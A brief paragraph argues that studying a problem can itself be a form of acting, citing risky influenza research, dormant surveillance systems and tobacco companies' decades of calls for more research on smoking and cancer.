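Studying a problem can't always be separated from acting on it. Some research is dangerous in itself, like the experiments on influenza viruses, and some preparations are already actions, such as building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it switched off. Calls for research can also be a way to avoid acting. Tobacco companies spent decades saying scientists needed to learn more about smoking and cancer, long after the evidence was good enough to act on.
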